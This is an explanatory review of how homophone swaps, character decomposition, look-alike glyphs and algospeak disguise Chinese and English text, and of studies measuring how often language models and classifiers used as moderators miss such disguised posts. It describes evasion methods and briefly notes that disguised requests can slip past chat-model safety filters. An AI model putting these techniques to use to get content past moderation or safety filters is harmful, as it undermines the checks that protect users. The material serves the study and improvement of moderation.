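# How Large Language Models Handle Text Obfuscated to Evade Content Moderation: Homophone Swaps, Character Decomposition and Geometric Distortion

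## What is obfuscated text, and what is it meant to get past?

Obfuscated text is writing that someone has altered so that people can still read it but automated systems may not be able to. For example, a writer can disguise the Chinese phrase 行吧 (*xíng ba*, roughly "all right then") by replacing the first character with 形 ("shape"), which is pronounced the same, to get 形吧. The writer can also split both characters into their components and set these side by side, as 彳亍口巴. English letters have no such components, but they can be turned upside down. The word "moon" becomes uooɯ, with an ordinary u standing for the inverted n and a phonetic symbol for the inverted m.

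The split form of 行吧 is an example of Chinese internet slang from *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which sorts such slang by whether the alteration works on sound, shape or meaning. Homophone swaps work on sound. Character decomposition (writing a character's parts as separate characters) and geometric distortion (inverting, rotating or deforming characters) work on shape. An emoji that stands for the thing it depicts works on meaning, and one sentence may mix all of these. A method closely related to decomposition uses look-alikes from another script. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models moderate altered Chinese, shows 加 ("add") split into 力口 and then rewritten as カロ, two Japanese letters that look almost the same.

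Obfuscated text is meant to be readable by people but not by machines. This differs from encryption in the usual sense, which shuts out people who lack the key, even if a computer could break the cipher. In the definition given by Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, speakers change the surface of what they write so that the audience can recover the meaning while fully automated moderation becomes less likely to detect it. Heavier alteration should lower both detection and understanding, so a writer who changes too much would lose most of the audience as well.

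To test this, Fillies and colleagues made 700 altered versions of twenty English sentences of Covid-19 misinformation, changing between about 10% and 50% of the words in seven ways. They then asked seven language models to judge the sentences and, separately, to restore the original words. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, detected less of the misinformation as more words were changed, whichever method was used, but the size of the drop varied widely. When the researchers only misspelled words, the model restored most of them and still flagged over 80% of the sentences at the heaviest setting. A single unfamiliar code word cut correct restoration to 40%. The study used models in place of human readers as well as moderators, so the restoration results are only indirect evidence of what people would understand.

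### The systems on the other side

The oldest automated check is the keyword list. Software compares each post with a list of banned strings and blocks, masks or deletes whatever matches. Better versions ignore spaces and punctuation, so that a ban on "you" also catches "y o u". Such lists can get very long. In 2017 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined more than 180,000 blacklisted keywords from Chinese mobile games, for which there is no central list and each company compiles its own. But the software matches strings literally, so a list that contains 行吧 misses 形吧 until somebody adds it, and a ban on "ass" also catches "assistance" unless somebody adds an exception.

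A trained classifier can flag a post without a literal match. Its developers fit a model to posts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The model then scores each new post, and the platform chooses the score above which it acts. A classifier handles paraphrase far better than a blocklist does, but if few of its training examples contained split characters, it has had little chance to learn what they stand for.

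More recently, platforms and researchers have used general-purpose language models as moderators. The operator doesn't need to train a model, only to write out the rule, attach the post and ask for a verdict. Wang and colleagues had each of 12 models copy out the visible text, restore the intended message, summarise its meaning and pick one of four labels. Because such models have learned from enormous amounts of online writing, presumably including disguised writing, they might be expected to recognise a homophone that gets past a word list, but this has to be tested. The term "moderation model" covers both trained classifiers and language models used this way.

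Chat models also have a safety filter, which checks what users send or what the model answers and is separate from the refusals the model learned in training. A disguised request that gets past this filter helps the sender only if the chat model can work out the message the filter missed, whereas a disguised post that gets past a social platform's moderation only has to be decoded by human readers.

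### Characters, components and sounds

A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable, and modern words average about two syllables. Most characters consist of smaller parts called components. For example, 加 has 力 ("strength") on the left and 口 ("mouth") on the right. A 1997 Chinese national standard lists 560 basic components, which are enough to form all 20,902 characters in the set it covers. 口 appears in about a fifth of the characters in one large dictionary. Many components, including 力 and 口, are also characters in their own right, so a writer can type them like any other character. Some are not, such as 疒, which marks words for illness. Dictionaries file each character under one component, called its radical, which often hints at the character's meaning. The radical of 加 is 力.

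Pinyin is the standard spelling of Mandarin sounds in Latin letters, with marks for tone. Tone distinguishes one word from another: *mā* (妈) is "mother", *má* (麻) "hemp", *mǎ* (马) "horse" and *mà* (骂) "to scold". There is also a neutral tone for weak syllables. Mandarin has about 1,300 different syllables counting tones, and a little over 400 ignoring them. Modern Chinese has more than 10,000 characters, so even counting tones, there are more than seven characters per syllable on average. Some syllables have far more. In a dictionary of 7,785 characters, 131 are pronounced *yi* in one tone or another. Many characters sound alike partly because the sound system became simpler while the written forms stayed distinct. 支, 脂 and 之, for example, once had different pronunciations but are now all *zhī*.

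This causes little trouble in speech, because two-syllable words are ambiguous much less often than single syllables, but it gives writers many sound-alikes to choose from. A homophone has the same sound as the character it replaces. A near-homophone differs slightly, in tone or in part of the syllable, as when users write 主播 (*zhǔbō*, "streamer") as 主包 (*zhǔbāo*). Making the swap also takes little effort, since most people type Chinese by entering pinyin and picking from a list of candidate characters, where the wrong character with the right sound is usually one keystroke away.

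### Tokens and errors

A language model processes text as numbers. A program first splits the text into tokens, often single characters or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The characters 行 and 形 have different numbers, and the numbers themselves don't encode that the two sound alike, or that 彳 and 亍 side by side look like 行.

Moderation can go wrong in two directions, and the usual measures weigh them differently. Suppose a moderation model checks 100 posts, of which 20 are harmful and 80 harmless. It flags 16 posts, 12 of them harmful. The 8 harmful posts that it passes are false negatives, and the 4 harmless posts that it flags are false positives. Recall is the share of harmful posts that the model catches: 12 of 20, or 60%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 12 of 16, or 75%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

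F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which comes to 0.67 in this case. One can also give each kind of error as a rate. The false-negative rate is 8 out of 20 harmful posts, or 40%, and the false-positive rate is 4 out of 80 harmless ones, or 5%.

A model that flagged all 100 posts would have a recall of 100%, but its precision would be 20% and its F1 0.33, because every harmless post would be a false positive. So a high detection rate on obfuscated text means little unless we know how often the model also flags harmless text that looks just as odd. Flagging text because it looks unusual is called overcorrection.

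All of these figures depend on deciding which posts are harmful, and people disagree about that. Wang and colleagues count a post as harmful if it attacks a social group or abuses an individual. They group posts too vague to judge with harmless ones, so flagging a vague post counts as a false positive. Two annotators labelled all 980 posts independently. Their agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the researchers had to reconcile the labels afterwards. The researchers also compared how each model classified an altered post with how it classified the plain version. This comparison is more reliable than any single error rate because a doubtful label applies to both versions.

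### River crab, Martian script and "abstract" language

Evasive spelling is older than language models. In 2004 the Chinese Communist Party announced the goal of a "harmonious society", and the government cited that goal as a reason for censoring the internet. Users began to say that a deleted post had been "harmonised" (和谐, *héxié*). When censors blocked that word, users switched to 河蟹 (*héxiè*), "river crab", which differs only in the tone of the second syllable. Some then wrote 水产, "aquatic product", which is linked to "river crab" by meaning and not by sound, so a table of homophones would not connect it to 和谐.

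Martian script (火星文) began as play in Taiwan, around typing software and online games. Its users replaced characters with sound-alikes, look-alikes, phonetic symbols and foreign letters; 强 ("strong"), for example, became 弓虽. In 2006, Taiwan's university entrance examination asked students to interpret it, but the examiners dropped such questions after protests. Teenagers on the mainland adopted the script around 2008, and users there found that posts written in it passed keyword filters more easily. In 2020, when censors suppressed information about Ai Fen, a doctor in Wuhan, people used the script to keep sharing that information.

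With Chouxiang language, it is less clear that evasion came first. The name means "abstract" (抽象), and Lin and colleagues date the style to around 2015 and trace it to the live-streaming site Douyu, where the streamer Li Gan used the word as a catchphrase for things that exasperated or baffled him. They describe the style as a way to vent and to evade censorship, but by their own account, only some of the early viewers who traded insults with Li disguised their swearing with homophones or stray punctuation, and most swore openly. Disguise became more important later, when a recording of another streamer's five-minute tirade spread across the Chinese internet and its profanity kept triggering automated censorship, so users replaced the banned words with emojis. Since then, "abstract" has come to mean funny or eccentric as much as anything negative, and young people use the style for jokes,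 complaints and self-mockery. A disguised sentence in Chinese may therefore be harmless, and a moderation model that treats the disguise itself as evidence of harm will often be wrong.

English has obfuscated text too. In the 1980s, bulletin board users developed leet, which replaces letters with numbers, so that "leet" becomes "1337". A newer form is called algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". *Among the New Words*, a column in the journal *American Speech*, cites research that found seven families of such strategies on TikTok, and notes that people avoid some words merely because they assume the platform suppresses them. The best-known example is probably "unalive" for "kill". In a 2025 interview with Reuters, the linguist Adam Aleksic traced it to an animated Spider-Man series and said that children now write school essays in which Hamlet contemplates "unaliving" himself. In a 2022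 poll of American social media users, almost one in three said they had used emojis or substitute wording to get around moderation.

"Unalive" is a new word rather than an altered spelling of an old one, and one reason most of the evidence on obfuscated text is Chinese is that English offers fewer ways to disguise an existing word. English writers can use respelling, look-alike symbols and inverted letters, but they have no character components to split. A respelled English word also usually keeps most of its letters, which can help a model recognize it, while a Chinese homophone may share nothing visible with the character it replaces. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) shows eight ways of altering a single toxic sentence, all meant to stay comprehensible to Chinese internet users. Yet most tools for undoing such disguises had been built for English, according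 to *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025), which proposes one for Chinese homophones. Because Chinese posed a harder problem and had fewer tools, several groups have published Chinese test sets in the past few years. Some of these sets share material. Wang and colleagues took their posts from three earlier collections, including the one behind *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, so papers that agree have sometimes tested the same posts.

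## Why can people read what the model misses?

If a chat service bans the phrase 行吧 ("all right then"), users can write its homophone 形吧 or its split form 彳亍口巴 instead. A Chinese reader recognizes the original phrase from the sound of the homophone or the look of the split form. Software that works on text alone receives neither sound nor appearance, so it has to connect the three forms in some other way.

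| Form | Keyword list | Token numbers (made up) | What the characters usually mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 行吧 | match | 1001, 1002 | "go" or "OK", then a particle that softens a statement |
| 形吧 | no match | 2417, 1002 | "shape", then the same particle |
| 彳亍口巴 | no match | 3390, 5120, 88, 764 | 彳亍, a literary word for walking slowly; "mouth"; 巴, common in foreign names such as 巴黎 (Paris) |

The keyword list stops only the plain form. A language model's input depends on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025), a test of how well models handle the letters of words and the parts of characters, measured an average of 1.2 characters per token in Chinese, against about three in English. 行吧 may therefore be one token or two. A rare character such as 亍 may have no token of its own, in which case the tokenizer breaks it into several pieces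 that mean nothing by themselves. The table assumes one token per character, and its numbers are only illustrative because every tokenizer has its own list of tokens.

For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Training adjusts these embeddings until tokens with similar meanings or uses have similar ones, as Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) explain in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*. The embedding for 形 reflects its use in words for shape and form. It has no particular connection with 行 unless people often wrote one for the other in the training text, as can happen with established slang. If 彳亍口巴 appeared often enough in that text, the model may have learned the whole string as an odd way of writing "all right then".

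The model's later layers combine the vectors of neighbouring tokens, so context can supply meaning that the characters themselves don't. If somebody asks "Shall we eat at six?" and the answer is 形吧, it makes sense as "all right" but not as "shape". If 形吧 stands alone, the model has much less information about what it means.

Context can help a model read heavily disguised text, but it also biases the model towards familiar wording. Alexander and colleagues wanted to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots, so they disguised a textbook exercise that asks whether the product of a nonzero rational number and an irrational number is always irrational. Popular chatbots still answered correctly when nearly every character had been altered and people found the question hard to read. When the researchers deleted the word "rational" from "nonzero rational number", the chatbots put it back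 and proved the textbook statement, although the question now had a different answer (√2 × √2 = 2, which is rational). In another version, the exercise asked about 7x instead of x, with the 7 in disguise, and ChatGPT answered as if the 7 weren't there. These are single examples, not measured rates, but they suggest that a model restores the most likely message even when the writer sent a different one.

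### How far does an altered sentence move?

Wang and colleagues begin their paper by trying to measure the effect of such changes. They used BGE-M3, a model that turns a whole text into a single vector, to compare a sentence calling a group of people narrow-minded (小肚鸡肠) with three altered versions. The version with split characters, in which the idiom became 小月土又鸟肠, had a similarity of 0.67 to the original. A version with look-alikes from other scripts scored 0.58, and an "extreme" decomposition, which also split characters such as 肠, scored 0.54.

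The usual measure of similarity between two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of a. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

The three scores show that BGE-M3 represents the altered sentences differently from the original, with the largest difference for the heaviest alteration. Wang and colleagues call the measure "visual similarity", but BGE-M3 processes tokens, not pictures, so the scores don't measure how alike the sentences look. It is also unclear whether 0.54 is low, because the comparison covers one sentence and gives no score for a paraphrase or an unrelated sentence. BGE-M3 was also not one of the 12 models the researchers tested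 as moderators. Even a high score wouldn't guarantee the right verdict, since adding "not" changes a sentence by only one word but can turn an insult into a defence.

The scores are also a poor guide to human reading. Wang and colleagues showed two annotators 572 altered characters, one at a time and without context, and asked for the originals. The annotators got 99.1% right, so they did not need context to read these forms. They recovered every look-alike form, even though BGE-M3 placed the look-alike sentence further from the original than the ordinary split one. However, the researchers had already discarded any form they judged unrecoverable, and their reported percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 forms were look-alikes.

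### What models know about sound

A text-only model gets no audio, so it can learn about sounds only from writing, such as dictionary entries, pinyin printed beside characters, rhymes, puns and typing errors. English spelling gives some clues to pronunciation, but tokenization can hide them. Liao and Shi (2026) tested this in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. If a probe can predict whether two words rhyme, for example, the vectors must hold some information about sound.

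Liao and Shi used 200 pairs of words that rhyme and 200 that don't, excluding rhymes with the same last three letters so that matching endings wouldn't reveal the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from 2024, the probe's best accuracy was 80%, compared with about 50% for random vectors. They then put slashes between the letters, which forced the tokenizer to split each word into single letters, and accuracy rose to 85%. With the much older GPT-2, it rose from 66% to 79%.

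Chinese characters offer weaker clues. Many contain a component that hints at the pronunciation, as 化 (*huà*) does in 花 (*huā*, "flower"), but a token number doesn't include the components. Even so, models have learned the pronunciations of individual characters very well. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) asked for the pinyin of 5,345 characters that have only one reading, and language models generally did better than people.

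Using that knowledge is harder. Yue and colleagues took 1,098 common four-character idioms and used a program to replace the characters with homophones. 人杰地灵, which praises a place for its outstanding people, became 仁截帝聆, roughly "benevolent, cut off, emperor, listen". Such strings almost never occur in ordinary writing, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Native speakers recovered nearly all of the idioms in a smaller sample. GPT-4o recovered 62%, and Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model from 2024, recovered 35%.

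The researchers then split the task into two steps. GPT-4o converted 99.6% of the altered idioms into pinyin correctly, and when given the pinyin, it identified 94.6% of the original idioms. If it had gone through pinyin every time, it should have recovered about 94% (0.996 × 0.946) instead of 62%. Yue and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because training text often puts a word beside its pronunciation, but rarely beside a random string that sounds the same. The model would then have learned both steps without learning a direct link between the two spellings.

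A person reading 仁截帝聆 more or less hears the idiom, but a model may have to write out the pinyin first. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can do this unprompted. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 98% of the idioms, and its written reasoning suggests that it worked through pinyin. The small model Qwen3-8B improved from 15% to 56% when the researchers switched reasoning on.

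Ji, Hu and Hu (2026), in *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models*, tested newer models on the separate parts of the syllable: the initial consonant, the rest of the syllable (called the final) and the tone. In their main test, the model must choose the true statement from a pair, so guessing would be right half the time. For example, it is true that 摆 and 百 (both *bǎi*) have the same initial, final and tone, but false that 摆 and 白 (*bái*) do. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model run without reasoning, was correct 98% of the time when the wrong character differed in all three parts, 91% to 92% when it differed only in the final or only in the initial, and 73% when it differed only in tone. The older Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters scored between 51% and 56% on tone.

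Qwen2.5-7B evidently stores a character's tone but makes little use of it when comparing two characters. Probes that Ji and colleagues trained on the model could predict the tone quite well from the character's embedding alone, before any further processing. Training on audio didn't solve the problem. A version of the model that also processes speech scored 59% when two characters differed only in tone.

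Weak knowledge of tone may matter less for moderation than these scores suggest. To connect 河蟹 ("river crab") with 和谐 ("harmonious"), a model has to detect that the syllables match, but it can ignore the tones. Characters with several readings may be a more serious obstacle. For example, 行 is *xíng* in 行吧 but *háng* in 银行 ("bank"). Ji and colleagues gave models such characters inside a word and asked which of two other characters sounded the same. When the wrong choice matched the character's other reading, every model, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored close to chance. A moderation model searching for sound-alikes of 行 may therefore use the wrong reading.

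### What models know about shape

In the tests published so far, models have done much worse on the components of Chinese characters than on their pronunciation. Edman and colleagues tested open models from 2024, with up to 70 billion parameters, on splitting characters into components and putting components together. The best model split 16% of the characters correctly and assembled 23%. The best score for identifying whether a character contained a given component was 81%, but random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right.

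When Edman and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to spell out English words, for example turning "there" into "t h e r e", it got over 99% right. But when they asked it to add a given letter after every occurrence of another, it was right only 14% of the time. Its score on that task rose to 99% when they replaced each English letter with one from the Amharic script, which made the words unrecognisable. Llama 3.3 could clearly follow the instruction, and Edman and colleagues attribute its errors on English words to its strong tendency to produce real words. That tendency might help a moderation model restore a disguised word, but it could also lead the model to choose a common word that the writer didn't intend.

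In *The Impact of Visual Information in Chinese Characters*, Wu, Stratos and Xu (2024) compiled the components of 14,648 characters and asked models to list them in order. Claude 3 named the first component correctly for 70% of characters but the second for under 6%. GPT-4 scored 58% and 6%. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models relied on meaning, because the first component often indicates what kind of thing a character refers to. The top of 花 ("flower"), for instance, is 艹, which marks plants. They also think the models learned what they knew about components from texts that discuss radicals.

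To read split characters, a moderator has to work in the opposite direction, from parts to whole. When Wu and colleagues gave models a character's parts and their positions, Claude 3 named the right character 40% of the time and GPT-4 39%. A picture of the character didn't reliably help models list its parts. Claude 3's score for the first component fell to 9% with an image, although Baidu's Ernie 4 got 41% of first components and 34% of second ones. All of these models are at least two years old, and current ones are probably better. But the tests show that a model can write fluent Chinese but often fail to identify the parts of the characters.

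*VocalBench-zh* (2025) tested models that converse in spoken Mandarin and found that, like models that read text, they lacked knowledge of characters' components and structure. Including the components in the input helps. *CNM-BERT* (2026) describes a small model whose embeddings include a written formula for each character's parts and layout. On characters missing from the tokenizer's list, it scored 76 out of 100 at identifying the layout, while models that had only tokens scored 14 or less.

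*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that this knowledge comes from what the training text says. It describes a competition to train small Chinese models from scratch on at most 102 million words. In the part of the test that covered characters, models had to choose, for example, between statements that the outer part of 阁 is 门 (true) or 包 (false), or between true and false statements about which characters sound alike. The four small models that the organisers trained on ordinary text scored between 51% and 52%, barely better than guessing. The winning team scored 92% after adding nearly seven million words of generated text, mostly statements about pronunciation and structure, and also training its model to predict pinyin.

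That model's knowledge of sound carried over to new cases better than its knowledge of shape. It did well on homophone pairs that the added text never mentioned, but its success with components depended much more on whether the text had covered the character. This is to be expected, because a model that has learned that 机 and 鸡 are both *jī* can work out that they sound alike, while knowing the parts of 阁 doesn't help much with the parts of 验. A general model may therefore decode an unfamiliar homophone more easily than an unfamiliar split character, unless context or experience with slang compensates.

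### Misreading, failed recovery and misjudgment

When a model passes a disguised insult, the final label doesn't show which step failed. The model may have misread the characters, read them correctly but not recovered the message, or recovered the message but misclassified it. The same three errors can occur with an image of the harmless 彳亍口巴. A model could copy the last character as 已, copy all four correctly but interpret them as being about walking slowly, or restore 行吧 and then flag it as abuse.

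Wang and colleagues separated these failures using the written answers of their 12 models. They compared each model's copy of the visible text with the text it had received, then its restored message with the original, and finally its label with the correct one. They classified each response by the first step that went wrong. A copy counted as correct if its similarity was at least 0.85, and a restored message if it was at least 0.70, based on how many single characters would have to change. With these thresholds, all three failures were common.

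Their examples from GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, show the difference. One post, given to the model as an image, split 验 into 马佥. The model copied this as 马金, replacing the rare 佥 with the very common 金 ("gold"), and lost part of the phrase that decided the label. Another post, given as text, split 娘 into 女良. The model restored this as 女人 ("woman"), which changed the meaning, and labelled the hostile post benign.

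Models can often tell from meaning that a word doesn't belong, even when they can't work out the intended word. Yue and colleagues also gave models sentences containing a pun and asked them to identify the punning word and the word it played on. GPT-4o found the pun in 98% of sentences but the intended word in only 71%. In moderation, a model could therefore flag a post as suspicious without understanding it.

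Misjudgment is the hardest of these failures to diagnose. A model may restore a message perfectly and still mislabel it because the rule is vague or, in chat models, because safety training covered fewer kinds of text than general training did. But the thresholds also allow some failed recoveries to count as successful. In Wang and colleagues' example of a misjudged post, GPT-5.5's "restored" message still contained three split characters, including 又欠 for the second half of 喜欢 ("like"). Repairing them would take six single-character changes in a text of 28 characters. By the usual formula, that is a similarity of about 0.79, above the 0.70 threshold, so the response counted as a successful recovery even though another of the split characters was part of the name of the group the post attacked. Some of what this method records as misjudgment is therefore probably failed recovery, especially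 in long posts where the disguise affects only a few important characters.

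## How do sound-alike substitutions work, and how often do models miss them?

In Chinese, a writer can replace a character with almost anything that sounds like it. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) sort these substitutions into four types: other characters, Latin letters, digits and mixtures. The table divides the first two further and gives a harmless example of each.

| Form | As written | Intended |
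|---|---|---|
| Exact homophone | 蕉绿 (*jiāolǜ*, "banana green") | 焦虑 (*jiāolǜ*, "anxiety") |
| Near-homophone, different tone | 鸭梨 (*yālí*, a kind of pear) | 压力 (*yālì*, "pressure") |
| Near-homophone, different consonant | 孩纸 (*háizhǐ*, "child paper") | 孩子 (*háizi*, "child") |
| Pinyin | kaixin | 开心 (*kāixīn*, "happy") |
| Pinyin initials | yyds | 永远的神 (*yǒngyuǎn de shén*, "eternal god", meaning the best ever) |
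| Digits read aloud | 88 (*bābā*) | 拜拜 (*báibái*, "bye-bye") |
| Mixture | 1个鸡会 ("1 chicken meeting") | 一个机会 (*yī gè jīhuì*, "a chance") |

Because people usually type pinyin without tones, a near-homophone that changes only the tone is as easy to enter as an exact one. Other near-homophones follow regional accents. *Breaking the Cloak!* lists the usual confusions as z with zh, c with ch, s with sh, n with l, and final -n with -ng. Speakers who merge n and l, for example, pronounce 男 (*nán*, "male") much like 蓝 (*lán*, "blue"). A substitute can also be an English word, such as "eye" for 爱 (*ài*, "love") in a comment that Guo and colleagues collected.

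Some substitutions also run syllables together. 酱紫 (*jiàngzǐ*, "sauce purple") is 这样子 (*zhè yàngzi*, "like this") said quickly. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded language in online reviews, takes its title from 报吃 (*bào chī*), a contraction of 不好吃 (*bù hǎochī*).

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a word in the sentence 鸭梨好大，我想去散步放松一下, which literally means "The pear is so big, I want to go for a walk to relax." The grammar is fine, but a big pear is no reason to need a walk, so the reader tries the sound instead. If the reader ignores the tones, 鸭梨 (*yālí*) also fits 压力, "pressure". Putting that word back into the sentence gives 压力好大, a common way of saying that one is under a lot of pressure, which explains the wish to relax.

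### Matching by sound

A program can easily do the middle step by converting both the post and the list of banned words into pinyin and comparing the two. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) includes this method among the rule-based checks. A list that contained 压力 would then catch 鸭梨. But so many Chinese words sound alike that the program would also catch a lot of innocent text. In an example from *Breaking the Cloak!*, 干净 (*gānjìng*, "clean") matches 杠精 (*gàngjīng*, someone who argues for the sake of it) if the program ignores tones and the difference between -n and -ng.

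*Breaking the Cloak!* measures this problem on sentences that Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) altered automatically for *ToxiCloakCN*. A program that replaced every match with the banned word caught 93% of the disguised characters, but only 11% of the characters it changed had been disguised.

The paper's solution is to let a language model check each match in context. The model calculates the probability of the sentence as written, X, and of the same sentence with the banned word restored, X′. The program makes the replacement only if

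log P(X′) > log P(X).

The program leaves "wash the shirt clean" unchanged because "wash the shirt troll" is much less likely. When it does make changes, it starts with the replacement that raises the probability most and then recalculates, since each restored word makes the context clearer for the next. With Baichuan2-7B, a small Chinese model from 2023, 91% of its changes were to disguised characters, and it found 69% of all disguised characters.

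The same paper tested how well GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, could correct the disguised characters without such help. Their F1 for restoring whole sentences was 16% and 20%, compared with 70% for the combined method. The combined method had an advantage, because it used a cleaned-up version of the word list that created the disguises. The scoring also counted any answer of a different length from the original sentence as a failure. Replacing Baichuan2 with Qwen3.5, a 2026 model family, didn't improve the restoration of whole sentences (at best 67%). The method can only restore words on its list, so a new insult would get through whichever model did the checking.

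### How often models miss real comments

Guo and colleagues tested moderation models on sound-alikes that people had written, whereas programs had generated most earlier test sets. They collected 500 comments from RedNote (Xiaohongshu), a large Chinese social platform, half of them offensive. One of the milder insults compares someone to water, because boiling water is 沸物 (*fèiwù*, "boiling stuff"), which sounds like 废物 (*fèiwù*, "good-for-nothing"). The harmless comments also contain sound-alikes, usually as jokes or typing errors, so a model can't do well by flagging every odd spelling.

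Three native speakers labelled each comment. Their agreement on what was offensive was 0.82, far above the 0.33 for the posts that Wang and colleagues used, perhaps partly because Guo and colleagues had removed comments that were unclear without context. Removing them makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than a random sample of disguised comments.

In the main prompt, the researchers defined offensiveness, mentioned that the text might contain homophones, and asked for only a 1 or 0. For the five models that don't reason by default, they also tried a prompt that asked for a step-by-step analysis before the answer.

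| Model | Offensive comments missed (of 250) | Harmless comments flagged (of 250) | F1 | F1 with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 141 | 6 | 0.597 | 0.533 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 132 | 16 | 0.615 | 0.562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 145 | 21 | 0.559 | 0.510 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2024) | 119 | 37 | 0.627 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 104 | 38 | 0.662 | 0.616 |
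| o3-mini (2025, reasoning model) | 114 | 19 | 0.672 | – |
| QwQ-32B (2025, reasoning model) | 107 | 34 | 0.670 | – |

Every model missed at least 42% of the offensive comments. GPT-4o missed more than half, for a recall of 0.436, although only 6 of its 115 flags were wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best F1, at 0.672, but a model that flagged all 500 comments would score 0.667, with perfect recall and a precision of 0.5. o3-mini is more useful than that because it flagged only 19 of the 250 harmless comments. F1 penalizes false positives only lightly when half of the test comments are offensive, so the counts in the table are more informative.

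Guo and colleagues didn't test the same comments in plain spelling, so it is also unclear how many of these misses were due to the disguise. The models might have missed some of the insults anyway.

The models had the most trouble when one character replaced another. Guo and colleagues give separate scores for four of the models, all from the Qwen family. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.57 on character swaps, 0.74 on digits, 0.88 on mixtures and 0.89 on letters. On character swaps, all four scored below the 0.65 they would have got by flagging everything. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because swapped characters disrupt the meaning of the sentence. Another possible reason is that a swapped character can form another ordinary word, as in 鸭梨. Letters and digits stand out more in Chinese text and often belong to a few well-known abbreviations.

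The scores for digits and mixtures are very uncertain because they are based on only 32 and 29 comments, of which 13 and 18 were offensive. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on digits rose from 0.53 to 0.60 with the step-by-step prompt, but catching six offensive comments instead of five would produce the same increase.

All four models had a higher F1 on near-homophones than on exact ones, even though near-homophones should be harder to decode. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of exact homophones (130, against 370 near ones), but a small sample would make the scores noisier, not consistently lower. A better explanation is that only 30% of the comments with exact homophones were offensive, compared with 57% of the others, and F1 tends to be lower when offensive comments are rarer. If Qwen2.5-32B had performed at its overall rates on both kinds, catching 52.4% of offensive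 comments and flagging 14.8% of harmless ones, its F1 would still have been 0.56 on exact homophones and 0.64 on near ones. Its actual scores were 0.52 and 0.65, so the different shares of offensive comments account for most of the gap. For Qwen2.5-72B, they account for less than half. The test therefore doesn't show that models find near-homophones easier.

### Reasoning about the wrong sentence

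Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all five models worse in this test, although reasoning had greatly helped models recover disguised idioms in the test by Yue and colleagues. GPT-4o missed 157 offensive comments instead of 141, and its F1 fell from 0.597 to 0.533. None of the models flagged more harmless comments than before, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged 15 instead of 38. The prompt seems to have made the models more reluctant to flag anything.

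One of the comments, 这大厦避风了, means "this building is sheltered from the wind", but it sounds like a vulgar way of saying "this idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o missed the insult, calling the sentence an ordinary description with no personal attack and no offensive meaning formed by homophones. It addressed homophones because the prompt had mentioned them, but it never wrote out what the sentence sounds like. Qwen2.5-32B also took the sentence literally, explaining that buildings can provide shelter from the wind.

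A language model chooses each word based on the words before it. Once it has written that the sentence describes a building, "not offensive" is the natural conclusion, and further steps mostly add support for it. The insult in this comment also spans two visible words, combining the second character of 大厦 ("building") with the first character of 避风 ("shelter from the wind"), so a model that looked for sound-alikes of each visible word would still miss it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

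The difference from the idiom test may be that Yue and colleagues told the models there was an idiom to find. A moderation model isn't told whether a sentence hides anything, and most sentences that mention buildings use the word literally. Even the reasoning models o3-mini and QwQ-32B scored only slightly higher than Qwen2.5-72B did when it answered immediately.

### Does adding pinyin help?

Guo and colleagues got better results by adding a pinyin transcription without tones to each comment. In this transcription, the sentence about the building is identical to the insult. GPT-4o then caught 16 more offensive comments and wrongly flagged three more harmless ones, which raised its F1 from 0.597 to 0.651, but it still missed half of the offensive comments. Qwen2.5-32B caught 14 more and wrongly flagged two more, which raised its F1 from 0.627 to 0.668. They tested pinyin on only these two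 models. They also removed the mention of homophones from the prompt, so the transcription wasn't the only change, though removing the mention presumably made the task harder.

Xiao and colleagues reported the opposite a year earlier. They took 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, from ToxiCN, a collection of posts from Chinese platforms such as Zhihu and Tieba. A program replaced every word on a list of offensive terms with a homophone. For example, 太贱 (*tài jiàn*, "too mean") became 肽键 (*tàijiàn*, "peptide bond"). To imitate typing errors, it also replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence at random, a rate the researchers chose because sentences became unintelligible above it.

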